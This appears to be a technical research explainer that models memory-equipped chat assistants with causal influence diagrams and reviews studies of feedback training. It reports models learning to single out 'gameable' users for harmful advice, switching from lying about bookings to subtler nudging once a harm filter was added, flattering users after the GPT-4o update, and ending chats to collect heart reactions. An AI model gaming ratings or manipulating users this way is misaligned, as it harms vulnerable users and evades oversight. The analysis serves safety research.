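Action-advice matches the path in the diagram especially closely. The reply changed what the user did, the simulated user enjoyed the result, and later ratings in the same conversation rose. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well.

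In these runs, every user would reward harmful behaviour. The researchers then made therapy-talk more realistic by adding users who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

The model identified gameable users from a description of each user's history and character in its context. This description, which the paper's illustrations label "AI Memory", corresponds to $K_i$. For gameable users, it implied, for example, that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

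Further tests, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, show the value of this information. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the profiles about gullibility. When the researchers removed the profiles and made the opening messages identical, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

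However, researchers generated the profiles in advance, and nothing the model wrote could change them. The experiment therefore shows a model learning to exploit what it reads about a user, but it doesn't test whether a model would learn to influence what it will read later.

Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding general safety data improved the models' scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better. But in booking-assistance, with this filter, the model no longer lied about successful bookings but nudged users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the diagram, such a filter adds an influence of $A_i$ on the score without removing the path through the user's reaction, so the model is still rewarded for subtler ways of influencing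 that reaction.

### A newer replication

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of these environments with 11 models and half the users gameable. It used GRPO, a training method that compares several replies to the same message and reinforces the better ones. The models were again old and small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

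Larger models singled out gameable users for harm less often in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more often in action-advice and political-questions (+0.81 and +0.72). One difference is that therapy-talk included an explicit description of the user's vulnerability, as a memory note might, while in the other two environments the model had to infer it from the user's writing style.

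When the researchers changed action-advice step by step to resemble therapy-talk, the correlation with model size moved towards the therapy-talk result. Casting the chatbot as a therapist eliminated the positive correlation, but the value came close to that of therapy-talk only after they had also added explicit descriptions and removed the clues in the writing style. So a note that a user is easily led may make a capable model more careful with her. How far this holds for current models is unknown. It would also be unwise to rely on this effect, because the note about agreeable answers contains no such warning.

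### Training on the reactions of real users

Meta saw a milder version of the effect in a live product, where real users may be harder to game than simulated ones. Han and colleagues added their heart-predicting reward model to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the assistant in an A/B test, assigning users to versions at random. The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a small weight on hearts and by 28% with three times that weight.

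The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and the version with the larger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. People often give a heart as they say goodbye, so the assistant learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

Learning from follow-up messages has produced more encouraging results so far. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 real conversations, and it improved on tests of instruction-following, writing, coding and general knowledge. But older OpenAI models had written the replies in those conversations, so the model being trained could not try out ways of influencing a user. The researchers warn that users could steer a continually learning model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour, and that their method cannot by itself tell good signals from hostile ones.

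### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a product with both memory and user ratings is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes intended to better use memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment that did not include separate measurements of each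 change's effect.

Users cannot have rated the new responses that the model writes during training. The thumbs data therefore probably entered through a learned reward model, as at Meta, though OpenAI does not specify this. If so, the diagram for ChatGPT has arrows to the score from $Q_i$ and $A_i$, but not from $F_i$.

OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad increase. The diagram is compatible with both observations. Notes about a user can help a model tailor its flattery to her, but they can also give it more opinions to agree with, even if training never rewarded it for using the notes.

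Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests look at thumbs ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results were positive, as were most of the automated evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later described this as "the wrong call". According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the winning version did well because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was sycophantic.

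Ratings and reactions also have an effect through the A/B test. Even if the training score depends only on text, the company chooses between whole models partly by how users respond to them. This selection is an outer loop around the training updates, and it does not appear in the diagram of a single conversation.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

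OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction shows up largely in later conversations, so a reward based on it would no longer fit in a diagram of one conversation.

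## Step 3: Connect two conversations through the memory store and the user

To follow an effect from one conversation into the next, we draw the one-conversation diagram twice and add arrows between the copies. In the running example, the user complains about long, argumentative answers in conversation 1 and asks about leaving her job in conversation 2. Each node's subscript is the number of its conversation, so $A_1$ is the reply to her complaint and $A_2$ is the advice about her job.

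The diagram also needs the memory write $W_1$. Conversation 2 has its own write, but it comes too late to affect anything in the diagram.

The table lists every arrow for the case where a background process writes to the memory store and the score uses the thumbs rating. A different scoring rule would change only the arrows into $S_i$.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Within each conversation ($i$ = 1, 2)** | |
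| $H_i \to Q_i$ | Her needs and mood shape what she writes |
| $M_i \to K_i$ | The system can retrieve only what the store contains |
| $Q_i \to K_i$ | Her message determines which notes seem relevant |
| $Q_i \to A_i$ | The model reads her message (information link) |
| $K_i \to A_i$ | The model reads the retrieved notes (information link) |
| $A_i \to Y_i$ | She reacts to the reply |
| $H_i \to Y_i$ | Her reaction also depends on her state |
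| $Y_i \to F_i$ | Her rating reflects her reaction |
| $H_i \to F_i$ | Some people rate more often or more generously |
| $F_i \to S_i$ | Training turns the rating into a score |
| **Between the conversations** | |
| $Q_1 \to W_1$ | The write records what she said |
| $A_1 \to W_1$ | The write may also draw on the reply |
| $M_1 \to W_1$ | The process revises what the store already contains |
| $W_1 \to M_2$ | The write changes the store |
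| $M_1 \to M_2$ | Notes that nobody changes stay where they are |
| $H_1 \to M_2$ | She can edit or delete notes herself |
| $H_1 \to H_2$ | Most of her beliefs and habits persist |
| $A_1 \to H_2$ | She remembers the reply or acts on it |

The first ten arrows appear twice, so the diagram has 28 in all. It omits causes that the first reply cannot affect, such as a stranger's email that enters the memory store through a connected app.

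The diagrams for some products need two more arrows. If the user answers the reply in the same thread, the background process can read her answer too, which adds $Y_1 \to W_1$. The arrow $H_1 \to M_2$ covers edits that she would have made anyway, but a reply can also prompt an edit. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory summary lets users give instructions about which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. If she adds such an instruction because a reply annoyed her, the diagram needs $Y_1 \to M_2$.

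### The store route and the user route

The first reply can affect the second score through the memory store:

$$A_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to K_2 \to A_2 \to Y_2 \to F_2 \to S_2$$

Suppose the assistant answers her complaint by promising to keep its answers short and stop second-guessing her. The background process stores the line "User likes short, agreeable answers". When she asks about her job, the system retrieves the line, the model praises her plan, and she gives a thumbs-up.

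The reply can also affect the second score through the user's own mind:

$$A_1 \to H_2 \to Q_2 \to A_2 \to Y_2 \to F_2 \to S_2$$

She remembers the promise and expects agreement, so she asks the assistant to confirm that she is right to quit. Her wording leads the model to agree. This route also has shorter branches, such as $A_1 \to H_2 \to F_2 \to S_2$. If the first conversation left her fonder of the assistant, she may rate the second one generously regardless of what the assistant replies.

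The store route passes through $A_2$, which is also a decision. To apply the single-decision criterion to $A_1$, the analyst treats $A_2$ as a chance node that follows a fixed rule, called an imputed policy, such as "praise the plan if the notes mention agreement". If the imputed policy doesn't depend on the notes, the store route stops at $A_2$, but the user route can still continue through the branches that bypass $A_2$.

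If a developer removes the memory feature, the nodes $M_1$, $K_1$, $W_1$, $M_2$ and $K_2$ disappear from the diagram with all their arrows, which breaks the store route. The user route contains none of these nodes, so it remains. The user could even paste the old reply into the new conversation.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. One group's chatbot had no store and kept nothing between conversations. Another group's received a summary of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a survey.

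In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, disclosed more about themselves and became more willing to take its advice. In the diagram, these are changes in the user state, her messages and her reactions, respectively. Closeness grew no faster with memory than without it, but the number of disclosures did, though this result was exploratory.

The experiment shows that users change over repeated conversations even when the assistant remembers nothing. It does not isolate $A_1 \to H_2$, because the researchers did not compare different replies, and some of the change may come from users getting used to the task. To isolate that arrow, an experiment would have to vary what the assistant writes and measure the user later.

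### Keeping the graph free of cycles

Separate nodes for each point in time keep memory and replies from forming a loop. To check, write the nodes in the order in which they take their values:

$$H_1, M_1, Q_1, K_1, A_1, Y_1, F_1, S_1, W_1, M_2, H_2, Q_2, K_2, A_2, Y_2, F_2, S_2$$

Every arrow in the table points from left to right in this list. A loop would need at least one arrow pointing back, so the graph has no loops. The check works for any number of conversations as long as each node describes one moment or one uninterrupted stretch of time, though real products can't always be divided this way.

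**A write that the model reads back in the same conversation.** In MemGPT, a new line in core memory is in the prompt the next time the model runs. With one set of nodes, this would require the arrow $W_1 \to K_1$ and close the loop $K_1 \to A_1 \to W_1 \to K_1$. The remedy is to give each turn its own nodes, with a second number for the turn:

$$A_{1,1} \to W_{1,1} \to K_{1,2} \to A_{1,2}$$

All four nodes belong to conversation 1, so the note can raise that conversation's score by improving a later reply. It often adds little, because the model can still see the messages the note came from, unless the conversation has grown so long that the program has dropped them.

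The arrows also depend on whether the model writes to memory before or after it replies. If it writes first, the arrow between the write and the reply is $W_1 \to A_1$, and the store route starts at the write. The model bases this write on the text in its context, so $K_1 \to W_1$ replaces $M_1 \to W_1$.

**A thread that the user reopens.** Suppose she starts thread 1 on Monday, starts thread 2 on Wednesday, and returns to thread 1 on Friday. Monday's reply can affect Wednesday's through the store, and Wednesday's can affect Friday's in the same way. A single set of nodes for thread 1 would therefore have arrows running both to and from thread 2. Splitting thread 1 into parts 1a and 1b restores the order:

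$$A_{1a} \to W_{1a} \to M_2 \to K_2 \to A_2 \to W_2 \to M_{1b} \to K_{1b} \to A_{1b}$$

The diagram also needs direct arrows from $Q_{1a}$ and $A_{1a}$ to $A_{1b}$, because on Friday the model rereads Monday's part of the thread without using the memory store.

A reopened thread can undermine per-conversation reward. A user might start thread 1 on Monday, have a separate conversation on Wednesday, and return to thread 1 on Friday, after which training computes one score for the whole thread. Monday's reply could save a note to memory that makes Wednesday's advice more flattering, and the user could return on Friday in a better mood and give thread 1 a thumbs-up. Monday's reply would then have raised its own thread's score through Wednesday's conversation. Training each thread's replies only on that thread's own score would not prevent this.

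If training instead scores Monday's part on Tuesday and treats Friday's part as a new conversation, Monday's score is final before thread 2 begins. The analyst therefore needs to know when training treats a thread as finished.

OpenAI's dreaming is a background process that builds one memory state from many conversations, so the diagram should have one write node per run of the process, not one per conversation. For a run after conversation $n$, the write node has incoming arrows from the old store $M_n$ and from the messages and replies of all the conversations the process reads, and an outgoing arrow to $M_{n+1}$. There is no loop, because the process can read only what people and models have already written.

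A reply has no effect through the store until the next run finishes, but the user can carry it into another conversation within minutes. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the system regenerated the summary at the end of each day and people had one conversation a day, so the store was up to date before each conversation.

### How much the notes change the later reply

Several experiments test parts of the two routes by changing one variable, such as the notes in the context, and measuring the effect further along the route. A control incentive requires this causal influence, but the influence must also reach a score that training uses for the first reply. None of these experiments trained a model on the results of later conversations.

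Researchers have studied the link from the notes to the later reply, $M_2 \to K_2 \to A_2$, the most, usually in work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

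Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
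| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had much more effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Conversations with no information about the student also raised the rate, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. So the notes themselves probably had less effect than the last column implies.

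*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 combinations of a question and a set of stored memories. In 200 of them, the memories contained a belief or trait that should not have affected the answer, and the median model failed on 97.8%. In another 200, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the median failure rate was 53%. The remaining 100 tested whether models used helpful memories.

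The researchers searched for combinations that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad, so these rates do not show how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. The comparisons within the study are more informative. Swapping the memories at random between questions cut the failures from unrelated memories by a factor of 2 to 12, so the content of the memories mattered. Models also differed greatly from one another, and GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the sycophancy questions but only 4% of those with unrelated memories.

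The researchers also varied the link $M_2 \to K_2$ by retrieving only memories sufficiently similar to the question. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0% to 60%, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

In both studies, the models received ready-made notes. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven memory systems, including MemGPT, had to extract and retrieve notes from simulated dialogues. One of the five tasks asked factual questions that should have been answered without regard to the user's history. For example, a user's fondness for a city should not affect the answer to a question about which city is a capital. With the memory systems, accuracy on this task fell from 74% to between 56% and 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 49% to between 26% and 36% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

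Putting the whole dialogue in the context also lowered accuracy, to 62% and 31%, which means much of the harm came from the user's earlier remarks rather than from how the systems stored them. With three of the systems, 61–62% of errors occurred even though the system had found the relevant memory, so poor retrieval was not the main problem either.

Even accurate notes can have this effect. *Memadapter* (2026) selected test questions whose memories were all accurate and relevant, and adding the memories still reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that were correct without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these moved towards the memory. So a note about agreeable answers could distort advice about a job even if it describes the user correctly.

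Once a note is in the context, telling the model how to treat it may not help much. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested questions on which a stored claim contradicted the evidence given to the model. The memory misled the model in 91.7% of cases when the system inserted it unchanged, and in 82–86% when the system filtered the notes or labelled them with their permitted uses, compared with 0% when there was no memory.

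### From the first reply to the second

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) varied what the assistant had written in the earlier conversation, which none of these studies did. Theirs is therefore the closest test of the store route from $A_1$ to $A_2$. They simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken view and the assistant either supported or criticised it. A memory system processed each conversation, and a model then answered a related question with the retrieved memories in its context.

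The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly without memory and counted how often it gave the user's mistaken answer with memory. The table shows the results for questions about moral dilemmas.

| Memory system | Assistant had supported the mistake | Assistant had criticised it | Assistant had criticised it and user had conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 24.8% | 15.7% | Lower (also for this system) |
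| MemOS | 43.7% | 31.0% | 5.8% |
| Mem0 | 43.7% | 42.1% | 6.9% |

The assistant's earlier stance made a difference of 9 points with Zep and 13 with MemOS, but less than 2 with Mem0. The arrow $A_1 \to W_1$ therefore depends heavily on the memory system. Bensal and colleagues suspect that extraction keeps snippets of what the user said and discards the assistant's corrections.

The last column shows a much larger effect when the user changed her mind, so a reply could also affect the store through her answer, along $A_1 \to Y_1 \to W_1$. The experiment measures only $Y_1 \to W_1$, because the researchers instructed the simulated user to concede, and real users may concede less readily.

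### How much a reply changes the user

The arrow $A_1 \to H_2$ requires experiments on people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks:

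- The first group used a chatbot with covert instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second group used the unmodified chatbot.
- The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a broader three-question scale, the effect was small but detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points and the broader scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

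One reason for the gap is that the chatbot often didn't deliver the covert message. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the message because of their assignment. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

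The researchers measured the 21-point figure immediately after the conversation, so it describes the user's reaction $Y_1$ more closely than her state at the start of a later conversation. A smaller experiment during the first four weeks is a better guide to how much persists. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

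Open persuasion can also change what people do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

The user who asks about leaving her job raises the subject herself and gets a whole reply about it. In that respect, her situation is closer to the open conversation than to the covert remarks, so the 1-point figure may be a poor guide to the strength of $A_1 \to H_2$ for personal advice. But these experiments were about politics and charity, and attitudes to one's own career may be harder or easier to change.

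Covert persuasion also made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it. They sent about as many messages as the control group, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. Without payment, some might have left before conversation 2.

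## Step 4: Decide which reward belongs to which reply

The two-conversation diagram has two scores, $S_1$ and $S_2$, but no utility node yet. Probably the most common drawing error is to make both scores utility nodes and then apply the path criterion to $A_1$. This builds the answer into the diagram before the analysis starts.

A diagram with one decision-maker adds up its utility nodes, so both replies would be chosen to maximize $S_1 + S_2$. The store route runs from $A_1$ through $M_2$ to $S_2$, so the memory store meets the criterion for a control incentive. It meets the criterion only because the diagram counts a thumbs-up for the job advice as a reward for the earlier reply to her complaint. If training uses each score only for its own conversation, that thumbs-up doesn't reward the earlier reply.

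A formula can contain the same assumption. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models a long-lived personal agent as an employee. The agent's utility for one task includes the term $\delta V_{t+1}$, where $V_{t+1}$ is the value of carrying on to later tasks and $\delta$ is the weight the agent gives it. Su treats $\delta$ as something a designer can raise, partly by letting the agent keep more memory. But memory only gives an earlier task a way to affect a later one. It doesn't determine whether the later result counts towards the earlier decision. For a trained assistant, that depends largely on how training assigns rewards.

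### The credited return

We can fix this by leaving both scores as chance nodes and giving each reply its own utility node. This node, the credited return $G_i$, is the total that training uses to reinforce or discourage the reply $A_i$. A credit edge, $S_j \to G_i$, means that training uses the score of conversation $j$ to train the outputs of conversation $i$. Both are bookkeeping terms made up for this analysis and do not appear in the literature on influence diagrams, but $G_i$ is formally an ordinary utility node.

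In most cases, it is enough to think of the credited return as a weighted sum:

$$G_i = \sum_j c_{ij} S_j$$

The credit edge $S_j \to G_i$ exists when the weight $c_{ij}$ is not zero. With per-conversation reward, $G_1 = S_1$ and $G_2 = S_2$. If training also credits each reply with the reward from the user's later conversations, then $G_1 = S_1 + S_2$.

Credit edges need different evidence from the other edges. An experiment on users can show whether a reply changes their later ratings, but not whether a training program counts those ratings towards the reply. To determine that, the analyst has to know how the program assigns rewards.

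To analyse $A_1$, the analyst imputes a policy for $A_2$, as in Step 3, and leaves $G_2$ out. The diagram then has one decision, $A_1$, and one utility node, $G_1$, as the path criterion requires.

### The same diagram with one agent per conversation

Some readers may prefer to draw two agents. In a multi-agent influence diagram, each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives such diagrams a causal interpretation. Agent 1 would have $A_1$ and $G_1$, and agent 2 would have $A_2$ and $G_2$. The same model writes both replies, but training may use a different total to score each one. Once the analyst fixes agent 2's policy, agent 1 faces the same single-decision problem as above, so both diagrams lead to the same conclusion about $M_2$.

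Separate agents could follow different rules, but a single trained model has one rule for all conversations. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a forgetful agent, which loses track of what it saw or did, from an absent-minded one, which does not know whether it has already made a decision. Its example of absent-mindedness is a driver on a road with two identical exits. The driver scores 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither.

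If the driver could use a separate rule for each exit, he would skip the first, take the second and get 4. An absent-minded driver must use the same rule at both. If he exits with probability $p$ each time, his expected payoff is $4p(1-p) + (1-p)^2$. The maximum is 4/3, at $p = 1/3$.

An assistant may be in a similar position if nothing in its context shows whether this is the user's first conversation or her fifth, so a check of a real training process should also treat the whole policy as the decision.

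### Write, use and credit

The condition for an incentive to influence the next conversation's memory store can now be stated exactly. With the policy for $A_2$ imputed, $A_1$ can have a control incentive on $M_2$ only if the diagram contains a path

$$A_1 \dashrightarrow M_2 \dashrightarrow G_1$$

where a dashed arrow stands for a directed path of any length.

The proof follows from the path criterion in *Agent Incentives*, which says an incentive requires a path from $A_1$ through $M_2$ to a utility node. $G_1$ is the only utility node. The result holds for every imputed policy that uses only what the assistant can see in conversation 2. The converse does not always hold, because an imputed policy that ignores the notes can remove the incentive even when the path exists.

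Only scores have arrows into $G_1$, so the path must have three parts:

- **Write:** $A_1 \dashrightarrow M_2$. The reply changes what the store contains.
- **Use:** $M_2 \dashrightarrow S_j$. The store affects some score.
- **Credit:** $S_j \to G_1$. Training uses that score to train the reply.

If the write is missing, the reply cannot change the store, so there is no control incentive on the store, whatever training rewards. The reply can still change the user, so a control incentive on the user state $H_2$ may remain if training credits $S_2$ to $A_1$.

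If the system doesn't use a note, perhaps because the user has turned off retrieval, the note may stay in the store without affecting any score. To rule out the incentive, this must hold for every score with an edge into $G_1$, because a note that the system does not retrieve in conversation 2 might reappear in conversation 5.

Without the credit, the reply affects the store and the user as much as before, but their effects on $S_2$ no longer count towards $G_1$ and become side effects. A developer can remove the credit without removing the memory feature.

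Removing it has a drawback. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a small example that helps show this. A decision-maker sees the result of a coin toss and makes a choice. Later, it makes another choice, when it can see its earlier choice but not the coin. It gets 1 if the later choice matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to match the first choice to the coin and the second choice to the first, which always earns 1. If it couldn't see its earlier choice, it could earn at most 0.5 on average.

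The earlier choice works like a memory write, and the decision-maker has a reason to make it accurate because one payoff covers both choices. If the earlier choice had its own payoff, independent of the coin, the decision-maker would have no reason to make that choice match the coin. Similarly, per-conversation reward removes the incentive to store a note for next time, whether helpful or manipulative.

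### Eight cases

The table applies the condition to eight cases. The third column assumes per-conversation reward, and the fourth adds the credit edge $S_2 \to G_1$.

| Case | What happens in the diagram | Incentive on $M_2$ with per-conversation reward? | With $S_2 \to G_1$ added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | $S_1$ is final before conversation 2 | No | Yes |
| Rating of conversation 1 given after conversation 2 | Conversation 2 can affect $F_1$ | Yes | Yes |
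| Reopened thread with a single score | Conversation 2 can affect the rest of thread 1 | Yes | Yes |
| User-level return | Training credits $S_2$ to $A_1$ | Does not apply | Yes |
| Conversation 1 is a temporary chat | No write, unless the user saves the chat | No | No, if she does not save it |
| Background writer | The write depends on the transcript | No | Yes |
| Emptied store | $M_2$ is empty whatever the reply was | No | No |
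| Visible "memory updated" notice | The write affects the user's reaction now | No, but there can be one on $W_1$ | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the graph admits an incentive. The table assumes that $S_1$ is final before conversation 2 begins, except in the rows about late ratings and reopened threads.

**Late ratings.** Suppose the user leaves the reply to her complaint unrated. In conversation 2, the assistant praises her plan to leave her job. She is pleased, scrolls back and gives the earlier reply a thumbs-up. The path is

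$$A_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to K_2 \to A_2 \to Y_2 \to F_1 \to S_1 \to G_1$$

The graph's only credit edge is $S_1 \to G_1$, which per-conversation reward allows. So per-conversation reward rules out the incentive only if each score is also final before a later conversation can affect it. The graph still has no loop, because $F_1$ and $S_1$ move later in the order of events.

A reopened thread with one score for the whole thread creates the same problem, as in the Monday-to-Friday example in Step 3.

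A **user-level return** is any reward measured across a user's conversations, such as her long-term satisfaction or how often she comes back. It creates the credit edge directly, which makes a control incentive possible on her state $H_2$ as well as on the store.

**Temporary chats.** The table covers the case where conversation 1 is temporary. If conversation 2 is temporary instead, the note can still change the reply and the user's reaction, but there is no $S_2$ to credit in training, because OpenAI does not train on a chat while it remains temporary. Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* the option to read memories in temporary chats in late August 2026, so an analyst working with older logs should leave out the arrow from the note to the reply.

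If a background process writes the note and has no training objective of its own, the verdict depends on the credit edge, just as it does when the model writes the note itself.

**Emptied stores.** OpenAI lets users clear all saved memories at once. If the user clears the store for reasons unrelated to the reply, she cuts the path from $A_1$ to $M_2$. But if an unsettling reply prompts her to clear it, the reply affects $M_2$ along $A_1 \to Y_1 \to M_2$. With a credit edge from $S_2$, the assistant could then gain from replies that discourage her from clearing the store. The "No" in the table therefore covers only clearing that does not depend on the reply.

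**Visible notices.** Some products display a message such as "Memory updated" when they save a note. Suppose the user sees this just after complaining about long answers. She feels that the assistant has listened, and she gives a thumbs-up. The path is

$$A_1 \to W_1 \to Y_1 \to F_1 \to S_1 \to G_1$$

It passes through the write but not through $M_2$, so training can reward the assistant for causing a note that pleases her now, even though the note's later effects bring the assistant no reward. This distinction may not protect her much in practice, because the note most likely to please her, "User likes short, agreeable answers", could also distort the advice about her job.

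### What the assistant writes when it has no incentive

Suppose there is no path from $M_2$ to $G_1$. Then two replies that earn the same $S_1$ are equally good for training, even if one leads to a useful note and the other to a manipulative one. The assistant is indifferent between them, in the sense that both belong to optimal policies. We therefore can't predict which note it will write from the absence of an incentive.

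*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives an example of such a tie. A recommender observes whether a user prefers comedy or drama, and it receives a reward of 1 if she watches what it shows her. She will watch both her preferred type and addictive content. One optimal policy always shows her preferred type and another always shows addictive content, so the objective doesn't favor either.

For the assistant, factors outside the diagram have to break the tie, probably including habits from pretraining, the instructions for the memory tool, and chance events in a particular training run. A developer who wants good notes therefore needs another way to get them.

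Side effects need not be random, either. In another example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, though he gains nothing from the loss of the car.

Notes that favour agreement could build up in an assistant's store in much the same way. If agreeable replies earn the best ratings in conversation 1 and the background process records their tone, the notes will accumulate even though training never credits a later score to an earlier reply. Finding them would therefore not prove that the assistant had an incentive to influence later conversations.

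### When both replies are decisions

Imputing a policy for $A_2$ is a simplification, since training changes both replies. The theory of diagrams with several decisions has a condition, called solubility, under which an analyst can work out the best decisions one at a time. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define it by adding a node $\Pi^i$ with an arrow into each decision $D^i$. This node stands for the rule that the decision follows. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order such that, for each one,

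$$\Pi^{<i} \perp U(D^i) \mid \mathrm{Fa}(D^i)$$

Here, $\Pi^{<i}$ means the rules of the decisions earlier in the order, $U(D^i)$ the utility nodes that $D^i$ can affect, and $\mathrm{Fa}(D^i)$ the decision together with everything observed when making it. Someone who knows a decision and what the decision-maker saw would learn nothing more about the resulting utility from the earlier rules. One can then find the best rule for the last decision and work backwards.

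For soluble diagrams, van Merwijk and colleagues prove a complete test for value of information. An information link is nonrequisite if the observation is independent of the utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and its other observations. The analyst removes nonrequisite links one by one until none remain. If a link from a chance node survives, that observation has positive value in at least one model with this graph; otherwise it has no value in any of them.

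Does the test cover the assistant with memory? Take the single-agent version, in which both replies aim at $S_1 + S_2$, and try both orders:

- **$A_1$ before $A_2$.** The rule behind $A_1$ must carry no extra information about $S_2$, given $A_2$, $Q_2$ and $K_2$. But the path $\Pi^1 \to A_1 \to H_2 \to F_2 \to S_2$ is open, because the assistant in conversation 2 observes neither the old reply nor the user's state.
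- **$A_2$ before $A_1$.** The rule behind $A_2$ must carry no extra information about the scores that $A_1$ can affect. One of these is $S_2$, and the path $\Pi^2 \to A_2 \to Y_2 \to F_2 \to S_2$ is open.

The graph is therefore not soluble. This would be true even if replies had no direct effect on the user, because how much a note reveals about her depends on how the assistant obtained it. The note "User likes short, agreeable answers" is strong evidence if she complained unprompted, but much weaker evidence if the assistant asks everyone a leading question.

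The graph is not soluble because the assistant forgets between conversations. If the assistant in conversation 2 could see everything it saw and wrote in conversation 1, including the notes it retrieved then, both open paths from the earlier rule would close at $A_1$ or at the observations behind it, and the graph would be soluble. Memory systems that pass on only a summary or a few selected notes do not meet this condition.

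Carey and colleagues confirm that a nonrequisite observation has no value even without solubility. They could not establish a complete test for that case, but they proved that one condition in a more general criterion is necessary. The theorem by van Merwijk and colleagues also does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions, and they left control incentives to future work. The verdicts on $M_2$ therefore rest on the single-decision criterion with an imputed policy.

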